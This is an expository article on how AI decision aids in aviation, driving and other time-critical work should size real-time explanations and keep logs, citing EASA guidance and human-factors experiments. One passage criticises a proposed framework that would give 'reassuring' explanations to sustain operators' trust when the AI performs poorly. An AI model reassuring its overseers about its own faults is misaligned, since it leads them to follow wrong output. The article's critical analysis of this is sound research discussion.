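# Explaining AI decisions in time-critical work with short real-time explanations and detailed post-event logs

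## What time-critical work is, and when an AI's explanation can be given

Graded explanation is a way of deciding how much an AI system should display about the basis of its outputs to people working under time pressure, based on how much time they have. An explanation helps only a person who has time to take it in, so during an event the operator (the pilot, controller, driver or clinician who uses or supervises the system) sees a short message or nothing. The system also keeps an automatic record, from which somebody can later work out why it advised or acted as it did. The idea comes from explainable AI, a field that tries to make the outputs of complex models understandable to people.

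The clearest official statement of the idea comes from aviation, in Issue 02 of the *Concept Paper* from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), published in March 2024. The paper gives guidance on machine learning in aircraft, air traffic control and maintenance. The same problem arises wherever a machine's advice is useful only for a short time.

### The decision window

Work is time-critical here if it has a short decision window, the time between the AI's output and the last moment when a human response can still change the outcome. High stakes alone do not make work time-critical. A panel of cancer specialists may make a decision that determines whether a patient lives, but it can usually spend days considering an AI's recommendation and reading all the supporting material.

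Pilots have very little time to avoid a mid-air collision. The airliner's equipment commands a climb or descent, which they train to begin within about five seconds. A driver who has to take back control from an automated car also has seconds, and spends some of them looking up and finding the road. Resuscitation is slower. Teams commonly work in cycles of about two minutes between heart rhythm checks, so advice about the next step may stay useful for a minute or more. An air traffic controller can have several minutes to deal with a conflict if they spot it early, but may have well under a minute if they spot it late.

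Not all of the window is reading time. If the window lasts $W$ seconds, and the operator needs $n$ seconds to notice the output, $d$ to check it and decide, and $a$ to act, then the time left for reading an explanation is

$$r = W - (n + d + a).$$

In an invented example, two aircraft, Flight A and Flight B, are converging at the same level. An AI aid on the controller's screen displays an instruction to turn Flight A 20 degrees left. The turn works only if the controller gives the instruction within 40 seconds; after that, the controller needs some other measure. Suppose the controller takes 5 seconds to notice the message, 12 to find both aircraft and judge whether the turn makes sense, and 8 to wait for a gap on the radio and speak. That leaves 15 seconds for an explanation. At four words a second, the controller could read at most 60 words, using all the remaining time. If the controller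 is already talking to a third aircraft when the message appears, there may be no time to read an explanation at all.

Designers can sometimes give people more time to read an explanation by forecasting the decision. *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?* (2026) describes such a method for ships that steer themselves under human supervision. The software simulates the ship and the vessels around it five seconds ahead, reruns the collision-avoidance planner on the result, and repeats this until the planner first departs from the set course or the predictions become too unreliable. It then generates the explanation for a manoeuvre that has not yet begun, so the supervisor can read it before having to respond. The timing was chosen based on expert opinion and ease of implementation, so the method is more a sensible design than a tested result. The forecast can also be wrong, in which case the supervisor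 has given attention to a manoeuvre that never happens.

### Explanations, logs and attributions

Definitions of "explanation" vary, but most include a person. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) compares several and defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a member of some target group understand the matter in question, in a given context and for a given goal. By that definition, a correct printout is not an explanation for a reader who can't understand it. Leue and colleagues also allow the explanation to have a different context from the event. In their running example, a man fails to get a drink from a smart coffee machine, gives up, and later receives a notification about it on his phone. Graded explanation deliberately uses this difference in context.

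A log is the automatic, time-stamped record of the AI's inputs, outputs and state and of the operator's actions. In the controller example, it would include the positions and speeds of both flights, the version of the model, the displayed instruction, and the second at which the controller spoke. A person, or a tool that a person can follow, must still work out from this record why the aid chose a left turn. Having a log therefore doesn't guarantee that the decision can be explained, and deferring the explanation is defensible only if it can.

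A research simulator of British airspace keeps its logs separate from its real-time explanations. *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity* (2026) describes radar and clearance logs that the simulator can record in real time. It also describes coloured circles on the display around the aircraft that influenced an AI agent's decision. The circles are for a controller assessing the agent's actions as they happen. The paper argues that showing this controller every branch of the agent's decision tree would be neither helpful nor practical.

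The technical term "attribution" recurs in both settings. It means a score for how much each input contributed to one output of a model. For the left turn, the speed of Flight B might score high and the wind low. An attribution indicates what the output depended on, but not whether that dependence made sense.

### Trust, reliance and calibrated reliance

Trust is an attitude, which researchers usually measure by questionnaire, while reliance is whether the operator follows the AI's output or overrides it. The two often go together, but a controller who distrusts an aid may still follow it because there is no time to do anything else, and one who trusts it may override it out of habit.

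Neither measures calibrated reliance, which matters most for safety. Calibrated reliance means following the AI when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. Suppose an aid gives 100 instructions and 95 are correct. A controller who follows all of them relies on the aid completely and may trust it highly, but catches none of the five errors. Researchers cannot detect this problem in a study where the AI never errs.

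An explanation can be useful and still lower the user's trust in the system. EASA treats explainability as one of several contributors to trust, along with the user's past experience of the system and the predictability of its decisions. It also points out that an explanation warning of a malfunction will not make the user trust the system more.

In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control* (2026), controllers thought aloud as they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, run a simulated sector. A display showed which aircraft each agent treated as relevant. In one case, Hawk had flagged a slower aircraft because a faster one was catching up with it, at only 12 knots, and the controllers judged the agent overcautious. Without the display, they might have seen an odd instruction and not understood it. Their comments show that a simple visual cue can expose a poor reason.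 But these controllers were only observing and had time to talk, so it remains unclear whether a controller with 40 seconds and other traffic to handle would have noticed the problem.

### Four moments, and the people who need something at each

EASA classifies explanations by whether they are given before or during the operation. It further divides those given during the operation by whether they come before, during or after the particular decision or action.

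Before the operation, the explanation is what the operator learned in training about how the system works. EASA calls this latent explainability, meaning that users draw on what they already know to explain the system's actions to themselves. Training has no decision window, so the material can be as detailed as needed. *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control* (2026) proposes a training interface in which controllers replay an agent's decision-making step by step and move back and forth along the timeline of a conflict. A controller who has often watched an aid turn aircraft behind crossing traffic may understand the next such turn without being given an explanation.

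An explanation before the action matters most when the action changes what the operator has to do next. For example, EASA says a system that can lower the landing gear should notify the crew first, because the extended wheels change the aircraft's performance. Advance notice also avoids startling people. EASA wants users to have strategic information, which has long-term effects on the operation, during the action. The more short-term and tactical the information is, the more it belongs before the action. Explanations given after the action are mostly free of time pressure.

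When the AI only advises, as in the controller example, the human takes the action, and everything up to the spoken instruction counts as "before". When the AI acts by itself, the human supervises it. *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report from the research body Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), calls the first role "in the loop" and the second "on the loop". A person in the loop needs help deciding in a relatively short time whether to accept an output, while a person on the loop watches the system work and needs only the critical information that shows it is functioning correctly.

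| Moment | Who needs an explanation | What they do with it | Time to take it in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the operation | Operator, trainer | Learn or teach how the system normally behaves and where it fails | Hours or days |
| Before the action | Operator | Accept or reject the output | Whatever the decision window leaves |
| During the action | Operator, supervisor | Decide whether to step in | Seconds to minutes |
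| After the event | Investigator | Find the cause | Weeks or months |
| After the event | Supervisor, trainer | Correct procedures, prepare lessons | Days or weeks |
| After the event | Affected person | Understand the decision and perhaps contest it | Days to months |

Official lists of these people differ. EASA names developers, certifiers, operational users, and those who analyse what the system did, such as maintenance staff and safety investigators. Unlike EASA, CERRE includes the person affected by the decision, who in aviation would be the passenger. Neither list has a separate category for trainers.

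The time available is also an imperfect guide to when someone can absorb an explanation. Leue and colleagues cite earlier work by Bairy and others that proposes timing explanations according to the recipient's level of attention. Given the same 40 seconds, an idle controller can probably absorb more than one who is handling an emergency.

### What EASA says about time-critical situations

EASA defines explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how an AI application produces its results, "with the appropriate level of detail and with appropriate timing". Its guidance distinguishes two types. Operational explainability serves the end user during the work. Development and post-operational explainability serves engineers, certifiers and investigators, who want a very detailed view of the system's inner functioning. *Explainable Reinforcement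 Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) treats post-operational explainability as a separate third type, but EASA groups it with development because it considers the two groups' motives largely the same. Investigators therefore receive the same kind of explanation as engineers, and EASA therefore asks for recordings good enough to reconstruct an accident.

EASA gives four examples of explanations that come after the decision or action. One is for time-critical situations, where EASA writes that there will be "no need or benefit for the end user" in receiving an explanation in real time. In the others, the developer has scheduled the explanation for later for a justified reason, the user requests it, or the system gives it afterwards by design to reinforce trust and update the user's picture of the situation.

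"No need" and "no benefit" are different claims. Operators do not need an explanation if their training already equips them to interpret the output, and they do not benefit from one if they cannot absorb it. An operator with very little time to respond to an unfamiliar output would need an explanation but not benefit from one, so giving none is only the least bad option.

It is unclear how far the sentence can be relied on, because EASA offers it as an example and cites no experiment to support it. The objective it illustrates is less specific and asks developers to define the timing of explanations based on how time-critical the situation is, what the user needs and the operational impact. Two pages earlier, the same guidance states that users in more time-critical situations will require *concise* explanations, which is hard to reconcile with requiring none. The natural reading of the two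 passages together is that explanations should get shorter as the available time does and be omitted when there is too little, but EASA does not say how little, so forty seconds could be enough time for an explanation or too short.

EASA (2026) has published Proposed Issue 03 to succeed Issue 02. It adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and "advanced automation", where the human may be remote or absent; comments closed on 12 August. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unofficial blog summary of the opening chapters, reports that the draft keeps the division between operational and development explainability. EASA's announcement does not mention the sentence on time-critical situations, so it is unclear whether the draft keeps it, and the sentence is best attributed to Issue 02 alone. *EASA's Approach to Artificial Intelligence in Aviation* (EASA, 2026), a September paper for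 a conference of civil aviation directors, keeps to the milder principle that the level of explanation should fit the safety and operational context. More specific rules may follow, since *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the agency is moving towards requirements for each domain. Separate requirements would make sense because the time available for a decision differs so much between a cockpit and a maintenance hangar.

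### The case for grading as four premises

EASA gives the conclusion without much of an argument. Spelled out, the argument needs four premises, and evidence could count against any of them.

1. Reading an explanation costs time that the operator lacks. CERRE makes the general point that explanations take up human time and that too much information makes them less useful. For a 60-word paragraph in the controller example this is almost certainly true. For a coloured circle around Flight B it is much less obvious, because the controller has to look at Flight B in any case.

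2. Cutting the explanation does not harm calibrated reliance or trust. Testing this takes trials in which the AI is sometimes wrong, with and without the explanation, under a realistic time limit. If the aid has misread Flight B's level, does a controller who sees only "turn 20 degrees left" catch the mistake as often as one who also sees the reason?

3. A log can later supply what the real-time message left out. This requires that the system recorded the right things and that someone can get from the record to a faithful account of why the model produced the left turn. A plausible story that fits the data is not enough.

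4. Somebody uses the log. After an accident somebody will. But suppose the aid's instruction was a poor one, the controller gave it, and the two flights passed safely because Flight B happened to climb. No investigation opens, and unless a trainer or safety analyst goes looking, the only explanation of those 40 seconds stays in storage.

The premises support different parts of the argument. If reading a full explanation takes too long, that alone justifies shortening it, but it does not justify keeping a log. If the short version makes operators miss more of the AI's errors, a designer has to weigh those missed errors against the seconds saved. And if the log cannot support an explanation, or nobody opens it, the system has dropped the full explanation instead of postponing it.

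## What a short real-time explanation contains

A real-time explanation has to fit into the part of the decision window that the job leaves free, which was 15 of the 40 seconds in the controller example. How much it can contain depends on how fast people read and how fast the computer can work out a reason. Within that limit, the designer has to choose which facts to include.

### Fitting the message to the window

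The time available depends on the traffic. Suppose Flights A and B will lose their required separation in 130 seconds, and a 20-degree turn needs 90 seconds from the controller's instruction to open enough distance. The controller must then give the instruction within 130 − 90 = 40 seconds. An aid that predicts both tracks can and should recalculate this limit for every conflict, because the next one may leave three minutes or twenty seconds.

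The designer subtracts from this the 25 seconds the controller usually needs to notice the message, decide and act, which leaves 15 seconds to read it. If the controller is talking to another aircraft and takes 15 seconds to notice the message instead of the usual 5, only 5 seconds remain. The designer should base the limit on these slow cases, because a message that fits only the average case is too long when the controller is busiest.

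Marc Brysbaert's 2019 meta-analysis of 190 studies put silent reading of English non-fiction at 238 words a minute, or about four words a second. At that speed, the controller has time to read at most 60 words in the average case and 20 in the slow one. An eight-word message takes 2 seconds to read. A 120-word rationale takes 30 seconds, which, added to the other 25, would make the controller finish 15 seconds too late. Four words a second is optimistic, because it comes from people reading continuous prose with nothing else to do. Speech is slower still, at roughly two and a half words a second, and it competes with the radio.

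*Explain It for Safety*, by Schwammberger, Rakow and colleagues, compares two messages that an automated car could broadcast to a cyclist about to join a main road in front of it: "Please do not merge as this car cannot stop in time" and "Don't merge!" At four words a second, the first takes 2.75 seconds to read and the second takes half a second. A car at 50 km/h travels about 31 metres in the extra 2.25 seconds. This is an illustration, not an experiment, but the case for the shorter message is strong here because the cyclist only has to stop.

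Schwammberger and colleagues distinguish an operational explanation, which gives the recipient an action to take, from a factual one, which describes the problem. An air traffic controller needs to know the problem to judge advice such as "turn left", because the controller is responsible for both aircraft and may know a better solution than the decision aid's.

Their design method also includes a useful check to make before deciding on an explanation's length. Engineers first imagine an ideal explanation that is honest, takes no time and that the recipient absorbs perfectly. If even this would not reduce the risk enough, they look for a different safety measure. Otherwise, they replace the ideal assumptions with realistic ones and check whether the explanation would still reduce the risk enough. If the recipient is a certified automated vehicle, they can derive from its specification how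 long it will take to absorb a message. Schwammberger and colleagues concede that real guarantees are difficult to provide for human recipients.

### Producing the reason in time

The computer needs time too. Many attribution methods work by changing some of the inputs, running the model again and recording how far the output moves. To score the speed of Flight B, the wind and a few dozen other inputs in all their combinations, the software may need thousands of runs. Suppose it needs 2,000, and each takes 20 milliseconds. One after another they take

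$$2000 \times 0.02\ \text{s} = 40\ \text{s},$$

so the explanation appears just as the window closes. The figure of 2,000 is not extravagant. The standard software for Kernel SHAP, a widely used attribution method, draws slightly more samples than that by default, and each sample can require several runs.

The system can defer the calculation, which avoids delaying the operator but gives them no help at the time. Alternatively, it can run the model on many altered inputs at once. In batches of 100, the calculation takes 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds if a batch takes as long as a single run and 2 seconds if it takes five times as long. In either case, it would finish before the controller had noticed the message. Batching requires hardware that is available in a data centre but may not be in a cockpit.

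Using fewer runs takes less time but makes the scores noisier. With random sampling, the error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs, so cutting to 200 runs reduces the time to 4 seconds but makes the errors about 3.2 times as large. If Flight B's level and speed have nearly equal scores, that noise can swap their order, and the message then gives the wrong deciding factor.

For neural networks, a designer can also switch to a method that traces the output back through the network, which takes about as long as a few ordinary runs. DAIS's *Real-Time Explainable Artificial Intelligence* describes such a system, built by a British and American defence research programme. Its technique, Selective Relevance, runs live on a small processor near the sensor and highlights the parts of a video or audio stream that influenced the model. In footage of an explosion, it highlights movement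 at the origin of the blast and along parts of the leading edge of the debris cloud. DAIS places the work at technology readiness level 3/4, which means laboratory development, and gives no timings. It also recommends live explanations at least while an operator is getting used to a new system, which suggests that the display could be reduced as the operator gains experience.

In Schwammberger and colleagues' approach, engineers do most of the work at design time, when they build an "explanation model" from the system's diagrams and program code. The model links each possible action to the conditions that can lead to it. For example, an automated car might swerve into the oncoming lane because that lane is relatively free, the obstacle is too close for safe braking and the roadside is blocked. On the road, the software monitors the situation, checks whether anyone needs an explanation, looks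 up the part of the model that applies and puts it into words for the recipient. This look-up can be very fast, but engineers have to revise the model when the system changes. A learned component also has no diagram of its reasons to start from, so the approach suits a rule-based planner much better than the neural network that detects the obstacle.

With any of the faster methods, the reason given may not be the real one. EASA addresses this in one line, objective EXP-17, where it asks developers to ensure that the explanation is valid for each relevant output. It sets no threshold to help a designer choose between 200 runs and 2,000. A wrong reason could do more damage than none, because the controller would spend seconds checking Flight B's speed when the fault was in its level.

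### What competes for the space

Five kinds of content could go in the message. The table gives wording for each in the controller example, with reading times at four words a second.

| Content | Wording | Reading time | Fault it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended action | Turn Flight A left 20 degrees | 1.5 s | An instruction plainly wrong for the traffic |
| Goal | To pass behind Flight B | 1.25 s | The aid is solving the wrong conflict |
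| Deciding factor | Both at flight level 340 | 1.25 s | A wrong or outdated input |
| Confidence | Confidence 70% | 0.5 s | None directly; it suggests how hard to check |
| Domain warning | Outside tested traffic density | 1 s | Conditions the developer never tested |

Together these five come to 22 words and take 5.5 seconds. They fit easily into the 15 seconds left on average, but run half a second over the 5 seconds left in the slow case. An eight-word version such as "Turn Flight A left 20, B same level" keeps the action and the deciding factor and fits in both cases.

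A short explanation should keep the deciding factor rather than the goal because the controller can quickly check the factor. Suppose the aid has misread the level of Flight B, which is really at flight level 360, some 2,000 feet above Flight A. The recommended turn and the stated goal both look sensible, because the tracks do cross. The model may also assign the turn high confidence, because it is treating the two aircraft as being at the same level. Only "both at flight level 340" gives the controller a claim to compare with the radar label, and one glance is enough unless the label and the aid draw on the same faulty transponder. This check takes time after the message has been read, and a designer should include it in the decision time.

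Nothing in the table would reveal a different kind of fault, such as the aid leaving out Flight C, which lies on Flight A's new heading. Every line of the message would be true, but the turn would still be dangerous. A predicted outcome, such as a line on the radar screen showing where Flight A will go, would expose the problem. The controller would see the line run into Flight C without having to read any text.

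The best-known scheme for sorting the content of such explanations is the situation-awareness-based agent transparency model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published in 2014. Its three levels follow the psychologist Mica Endsley's account of situation awareness, in which a person perceives what is there, understands it and projects what will happen next. Level 1 covers the system's action and goal. Level 2 covers its reasoning, including the constraints it took into account, such as the shared flight level. Level 3 covers the outcomes it predicts and their uncertainty.

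The levels are kinds of information, and a higher level does not necessarily take longer to absorb. A projected track is level 3 and can be read at a glance, while a full level 2 account of how the aid weighed thirty inputs could fill a page. When time is short, a designer might do better to show one item from each level than everything from the first two.

Confidence is the easiest line in the table to provide and the easiest to misuse. It helps only if the number is calibrated, meaning that about 70 of every 100 instructions displayed at 70% turn out to be right. If the aid displays 95% for almost everything, the controller learns nothing from it. Even a calibrated number doesn't help the controller locate the fault.

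EASA offers its own list of possible contents under objective EXP-12, whose test is whether the recipient can use the explanation to assess the appropriateness of the decision. "Turn Flight A left 20 degrees" on its own fails that test unless the controller already has the full picture. The list includes:

- the goal of the action
- the assumptions and context behind the system's training
- its usual way of reasoning
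- the contextual elements it selected
- any trade-off between operational needs, cost and risk
- the sources of its data

Some of these do not belong in a 40-second window. The controller can learn about the training data and the usual way of reasoning in advance, as prior explanation. Data sources can merit a brief mention even under pressure. EASA gives the example of two pilots who reason from different weather values because their information comes from different sources.

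### How much detail, and who sets it

Five of EASA's objectives bear directly on the size and timing of the message.

- EXP-13 asks the developer to define the level of detail from the task, the situation, the user's expertise and the general trust in the system.
- EXP-14 asks that users be able to adjust the level where the system allows customisation.
- EXP-15 covers the timing of the explanation.
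- EXP-16 asks that users be able to get an explanation, or more of one, on request.
- EXP-19 asks that users receive information about unsafe operating conditions early enough to take corrective action.

They come from Issue 02 and are guidance, not law. EASA proposed formal specifications on AI trustworthiness in November 2025. Comments closed in March, and Ryan reports that EASA had still not responded to them in September.

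The trust factor in EXP-13 is questionable. EASA reasons that a user who trusts the system may accept fewer details, while one with low trust may ask for more. This plausibly describes what people want, but using it to set the level of detail works against calibrated reliance, because the controller most inclined to follow a wrong instruction would get the least information for spotting the error. Expertise also has conflicting effects, since a novice needs more explanation than an expert but probably also needs more of the window to decide, which leaves less time to read.

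An interface can show the eight words first and let the controller open the rest on request. This may solve these problems in a quiet sector, where the controller has time to spare. But opening the detail takes a decision and a hand movement before any reading starts, so someone with 5 spare seconds will rarely bother. Finding out whether people request the right amount of detail would take experiments.

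EASA describes three ways to set the level of detail. The designer can fix a default during development, which the developer can then test thoroughly, but a fixed level suits neither busy nor quiet periods well. Users can choose their own setting in advance. This allows for differences in experience, but a controller who picks "full detail" on a calm morning will still get it during the evening rush. Finally, the system can adjust the level to the context, within limits the designer set beforehand.

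Context can be as simple as the time left for reading. An aid that already calculates the window could display all 22 words when more than 10 seconds remain, eight words when between 2 and 10 remain, and only the action below that. An airliner's collision alarm always gives only the action. If the domain warning disappears when time is short, the controller can't tell whether conditions are normal or there was no room for the warning. The warning therefore has to stay on the display whatever else is cut. This also follows from EXP-19, because a warning deferred until after the event comes too late to correct anything.

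"Operating domain" here means the range of conditions in which developers have shown that the system performs adequately. A warning that the system has left this domain differs from the rest of the message because it applies to every output until conditions change. The aid can display it once, before any conflict arises, so reading it takes none of the 40 seconds. EASA adds in EXP-18 that training should include procedures for handling such warnings. Without a procedure, a controller who sees "outside tested traffic density" has to improvise a response.

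Some evidence suggests that a warning should also name the source of the trouble. In *Investigating Car Drivers' Information Demand after Safety and Security Critical Incidents*, Gröber, Fassl and colleagues (2021) showed 60 people online a video of a car on autopilot hitting construction barrels. Afterwards, 17 of them saw a console message attributing the crash to a hacker, 19 saw one attributing it to a sensor malfunction, and 24 saw no explanation. Participants did not think of a malicious intrusion by themselves, but those who believed one had occurred consistently saw it as critical. Gröber and colleagues conclude that the car has to communicate the source of the error. Because participants were answering questions about a hypothetical car that had already stopped, the survey does not show how much they could absorb while driving.

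#### Measuring the operator's workload

*Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more ambitious use of context, in which a system measures the operator's brain activity (through electrodes on the scalp), heart signals and eye movements. The system would use these to estimate workload, stress and emotion, convert those into a running estimate of trust, and adjust the timing, detail, content and form of the explanation to match. An overloaded operator then wouldn't have to ask for less information.

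Fernando and colleagues call this proposal a conceptual framework and report no trial of it. They cite experimental work for some of its parts, including studies that link brain signals to workload, and heart and skin signals to stress. They also say that researchers have rarely connected such estimates to how explanations are generated, and a controller would depend on that connection. A result they cite from Paleja and colleagues suggests that making the connection will not be simple, because adjusting the amount of detail helped novices under load but may frustrate experts.

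Some of the proposed rules conflict. One rule calls for short summaries when workload is high. Another calls for a clarifying explanation when the operator's physiological arousal jumps after the AI acts, because the jump may indicate confusion. In an emergency, workload and arousal will probably both be high, and the arousal may have nothing to do with the AI. The system would have to choose, without reliable evidence, whether to shorten its message or add another.

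A more serious problem is that the framework adjusts explanations to sustain trust. When the AI performs poorly, the framework recommends corrective, fallback or "reassuring" explanations, with confidence indicators to reinforce the impression of competence. Operators *should* trust an AI less when it performs poorly. Fernando and colleagues do discuss matching trust to the system's real capability, but reassuring operators about a faulty AI steers them towards following it. A system built on the same sensors could instead help operators catch errors, for example by keeping the deciding factor on the display when an operator is tired and accepting every recommendation.

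### Many messages at once

The arithmetic so far assumes one message, but two conflicts can arrive together, and then even very short messages may not leave enough time to resolve the second. Suppose the controller notices both after 5 seconds, and each needs 12 seconds for the decision and 8 for the instruction. With eight-word messages, the controller finishes the second instruction after 5 + 22 + 22 = 49 seconds; with 60-word messages, after 75. With nothing to read, it would still take 45. If both windows are 40 seconds long, the second instruction is late in every case, and the controller needed a single message that resolved both conflicts. If the second window is 60 seconds, the second instruction is on time with eight-word messages but late with 60-word ones.

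Operators of refineries, chemical plants and power stations have had this problem for decades. Britain's Health and Safety Executive found that two operators at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven faced 275 alarms in the 11 minutes before an explosion in 1994. That is about one alarm every 2.4 seconds, which is barely enough time to read eight words.

The industry's best-known guidance is publication 191 of the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA). EEMUA judges an alarm system by how often, on average, one operator receives an alarm in steady operation. Fewer than one alarm in ten minutes is very likely to be acceptable, and one in five minutes is manageable. One every two minutes is likely to be over-demanding, and more than one a minute is very likely to be unacceptable. For the ten minutes after a major upset, EEMUA treats fewer than ten alarms as manageable and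 more than 100 as definitely excessive.

These figures are only a rough guide for air traffic control, because controllers already speak to pilots several times a minute, while plant operators often have minutes to respond. An aid that issues one instruction every two minutes, at 27 seconds each including the eight words, takes up 22.5% of the controller's time. With 60-word messages, it takes up a third. At one instruction a minute, these shares double to 45% and two thirds, and the controller still has to handle all the other traffic.

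An explanation sent as a separate message adds to the message rate. Putting the reason in the same message as the instruction, or drawing it on the aircraft's track, avoids a second interruption. The process industries' usual remedies also apply to AI advice: ranking messages, merging those with a common cause, and suppressing any that require no action.

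## How explanations affect speed, accuracy and workload

In several experiments, people took no longer to decide when a display gave them more of the reasons behind a recommendation, and in some they decided faster. A calculation based on reading speed would instead add the time needed to read the explanation, on the assumption that the controller has to finish it before checking the traffic and deciding.

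Human-factors researchers call the amount of reasoning on display "transparency". They usually compare a low setting with a high one and make the aid err on purpose, so that they can count two kinds of success. The hit rate is the share of correct recommendations that people accept, and the correct rejection rate is the share of wrong ones that they turn down. Signal detection theory, a statistical method, combines the two into a score for how well people tell right advice from wrong, $d'$, and a score for how inclined they are to agree, $c$:

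$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[z(H) + z(F)].$$

Here $H$ is the hit rate, the share of correct recommendations that people accept, $F$ is the share of wrong recommendations that they accept, and $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A more negative $c$ means a stronger tendency to agree. In an invented example, a better display raises acceptance of correct advice from 80% to 90%, while people still accept 40% of the wrong advice. Then $d'$ rises from 1.09 to 1.53 and $c$ moves from −0.29 to −0.51. People catch no more errors than before, even though $d'$ is the usual measure of how well they tell correct advice from wrong advice.

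### More detail in the same number of seconds

Much of the evidence comes from a group at the University of Western Australia that has used the same task for years. In each mission, the participant picks one of two uninhabited vehicles (drones, ground robots or boats) to send to a search area. The vehicles differ in travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover them. The weights of these three qualities vary between missions, and conditions along the route, such as rain, change the vehicles' scores. An aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle, and the participant accepts it or chooses the other.

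The low-transparency display shows how much weight the Recommender gave each quality. The high-transparency display also shows which vehicle the Recommender rated better on each quality, with bar graphs of how it calculated the scores. If the Recommender left the rain out of its calculation, the rain symbol is missing from the graph, so an attentive participant can find the mistake.

Tatasciore and Loft (2024), in *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, gave participants either 25 or 12 seconds to decide. With 12 seconds, they used the automation's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A more transparent display improved accuracy overall, but it did not offset the harm done by the shorter limit.

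The result is consistent with explanations still helping under time pressure. Suppose accuracy fell from 80% to 72% with the fuller display and from 75% to 67% with the sparser one. The fuller display would not have reduced the drop, but people with 12 seconds would still be more accurate with it. A designer can't rely on a good explanation to make up for a short decision window, but this experiment gives no reason to remove the explanation.

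The group's next experiment, reported in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), also measured speed. Each of 131 undergraduates completed 200 missions, half with each display, and had at most 25 seconds per mission. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of the missions. With the fuller display, participants accepted more of the correct advice, reached correct decisions faster and reported a lower workload. The effect on the hit rate was large (a partial eta squared of 0.34, where 0.14 counts as large), and the effects on speed (0.09) and workload (0.07) were medium.

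The correct rejection rate did not change, although the graphs contained every error the Recommender made. As in the invented example, participants accepted good advice more often and became more inclined to agree, but they did not reject bad advice more often. The researchers timed only correct decisions, so the gain in speed may not extend to the missions that participants got wrong.

Of the 131 students, 67 also saw whether the Recommender was "highly" or "somewhat" confident, having learned that these meant 90% and 60%. Seeing the label made no overall difference to accuracy, speed or workload, because its gains and losses cancelled out. When it read "somewhat", the students rejected more wrong advice but also more correct advice, took longer and felt busier.

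In an earlier experiment with better results, McGuirl and Sarter (2006) gave pilots an aid for in-flight icing. Those who saw the aid's confidence in each case were less likely to follow wrong advice. But low-confidence advice was correct only 25% of the time, so always rejecting it was a good strategy. That would be a mistake if such advice were correct 60% of the time. A confidence label therefore seems most useful when "low" means "probably wrong", which designers can check before including the label in a short message.

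### Where the saved time comes from

More information can speed people up if it saves them work. Without the bar graphs, a participant who wants to check the Recommender has to find each condition on the map, decide whether it applies and do the sums. The graphs show the results of those sums. The net time an explanation adds is the seconds spent looking at it minus the seconds of checking it saves. If a coloured circle around Flight B takes one second to see and saves the controller four seconds of searching, removing it makes the controller three seconds slower.

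This saving can come from less checking, as Loft, Bhaskara and colleagues (2023) found in *The Impact of Transparency and Decision Risk on Human–Automation Teaming Outcomes*. Their participants also assigned vehicles to missions, with more money at stake on some than on others, and could pay to check the advice with a calculator. On high-risk missions they checked more, rejected more of the wrong advice and reported a higher workload. Participants with the more transparent display checked less and, unlike the others, took no extra time over high-risk decisions, but their accuracy and workload were no different.

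Loft and colleagues count the reduced checking and saved time as benefits. That is reasonable if looking at the display is as good a check as using the calculator, and the unchanged accuracy gives some support for this. However, operators would also save time if they stopped checking because the display looked thorough. High-risk decisions are also where a supervisor would most want the operator to spend the extra seconds.

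In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) sought to separate the effect of recommendations from that of additional information. They gave 142 students no additional information, a medium amount or a high amount. Each student completed 60 missions with a recommendation and 60 without, and had 60 seconds per mission. The additional information made decisions faster and lowered workload, but it significantly improved the choice of vehicle only when students also received a recommendation.

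Recommendations made participants faster and more accurate, but also worse at telling whether the accompanying information was correct. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that people scrutinise information more closely when it comes without a recommendation. This would help explain why more detailed displays often raise the hit rate without changing the correct rejection rate, since the advice itself discourages people from examining the reasons for it.

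### Letting the operator ask for more

EASA wants operators to be able to get more explanation on request, which would suit a short decision window if people asked at the right moments. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments that tested this with the vehicle task. In the first, 73 students each completed 50 missions with the low-transparency display, 50 with the high-transparency display, and 50 in which they could choose between the two. The Recommender was wrong on 20% of the missions.

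Across the two experiments, participants chose the fuller display on 41% of missions. They chose it more often when a mission seemed difficult, but the stakes did not affect their choice. Having the choice did not improve accuracy over either fixed setting.

Tatasciore and colleagues made the fuller display quick and uncluttered so that people would not be put off choosing it. In a real control room, where opening the detail takes effort and covers part of the screen, operators might ask for it less often. This evidence also suggests that they are unlikely to ask when a conflict looks easy, even if getting it wrong would be disastrous.

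In an earlier study that Tatasciore and colleagues describe, people who could request information did so on 68% of trials. They decided faster than people who had to step through all of it in a fixed order, with similar accuracy. So it makes sense not to require operators to go through every reason. But if the reasons fit into a graph that is always on the screen, a button for opening them seems to add little.

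The fixed high-transparency display didn't improve accuracy in these two experiments either, but it did reduce decision times. When the group pooled its experiments to date, the high-transparency display improved accuracy, reduced decision time and lowered workload. The gain in speed looks more dependable than the gain in accuracy. One possible reason accuracy didn't improve is that the two fixed displays alternated at random in the first experiment, so participants may have had less chance to get used to the graphs than in the 2024 confidence experiment, where each display had its own block of 100 missions.

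### A reason in words

The vehicle displays are mostly graphical, but Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) tested one-sentence written explanations in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*. They analysed data from 126 paid online participants, who steered an on-screen ship to find out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing it. Rounds had no time limit, but each allowed between 5 and 35 moves. From the sixth move, an aid highlighted the most suspicious ship and was right 87% of the time on average. Half the participants also saw a sentence giving the reason, such as that Ship 2 had shadowed them on 13 of the last 15 moves.

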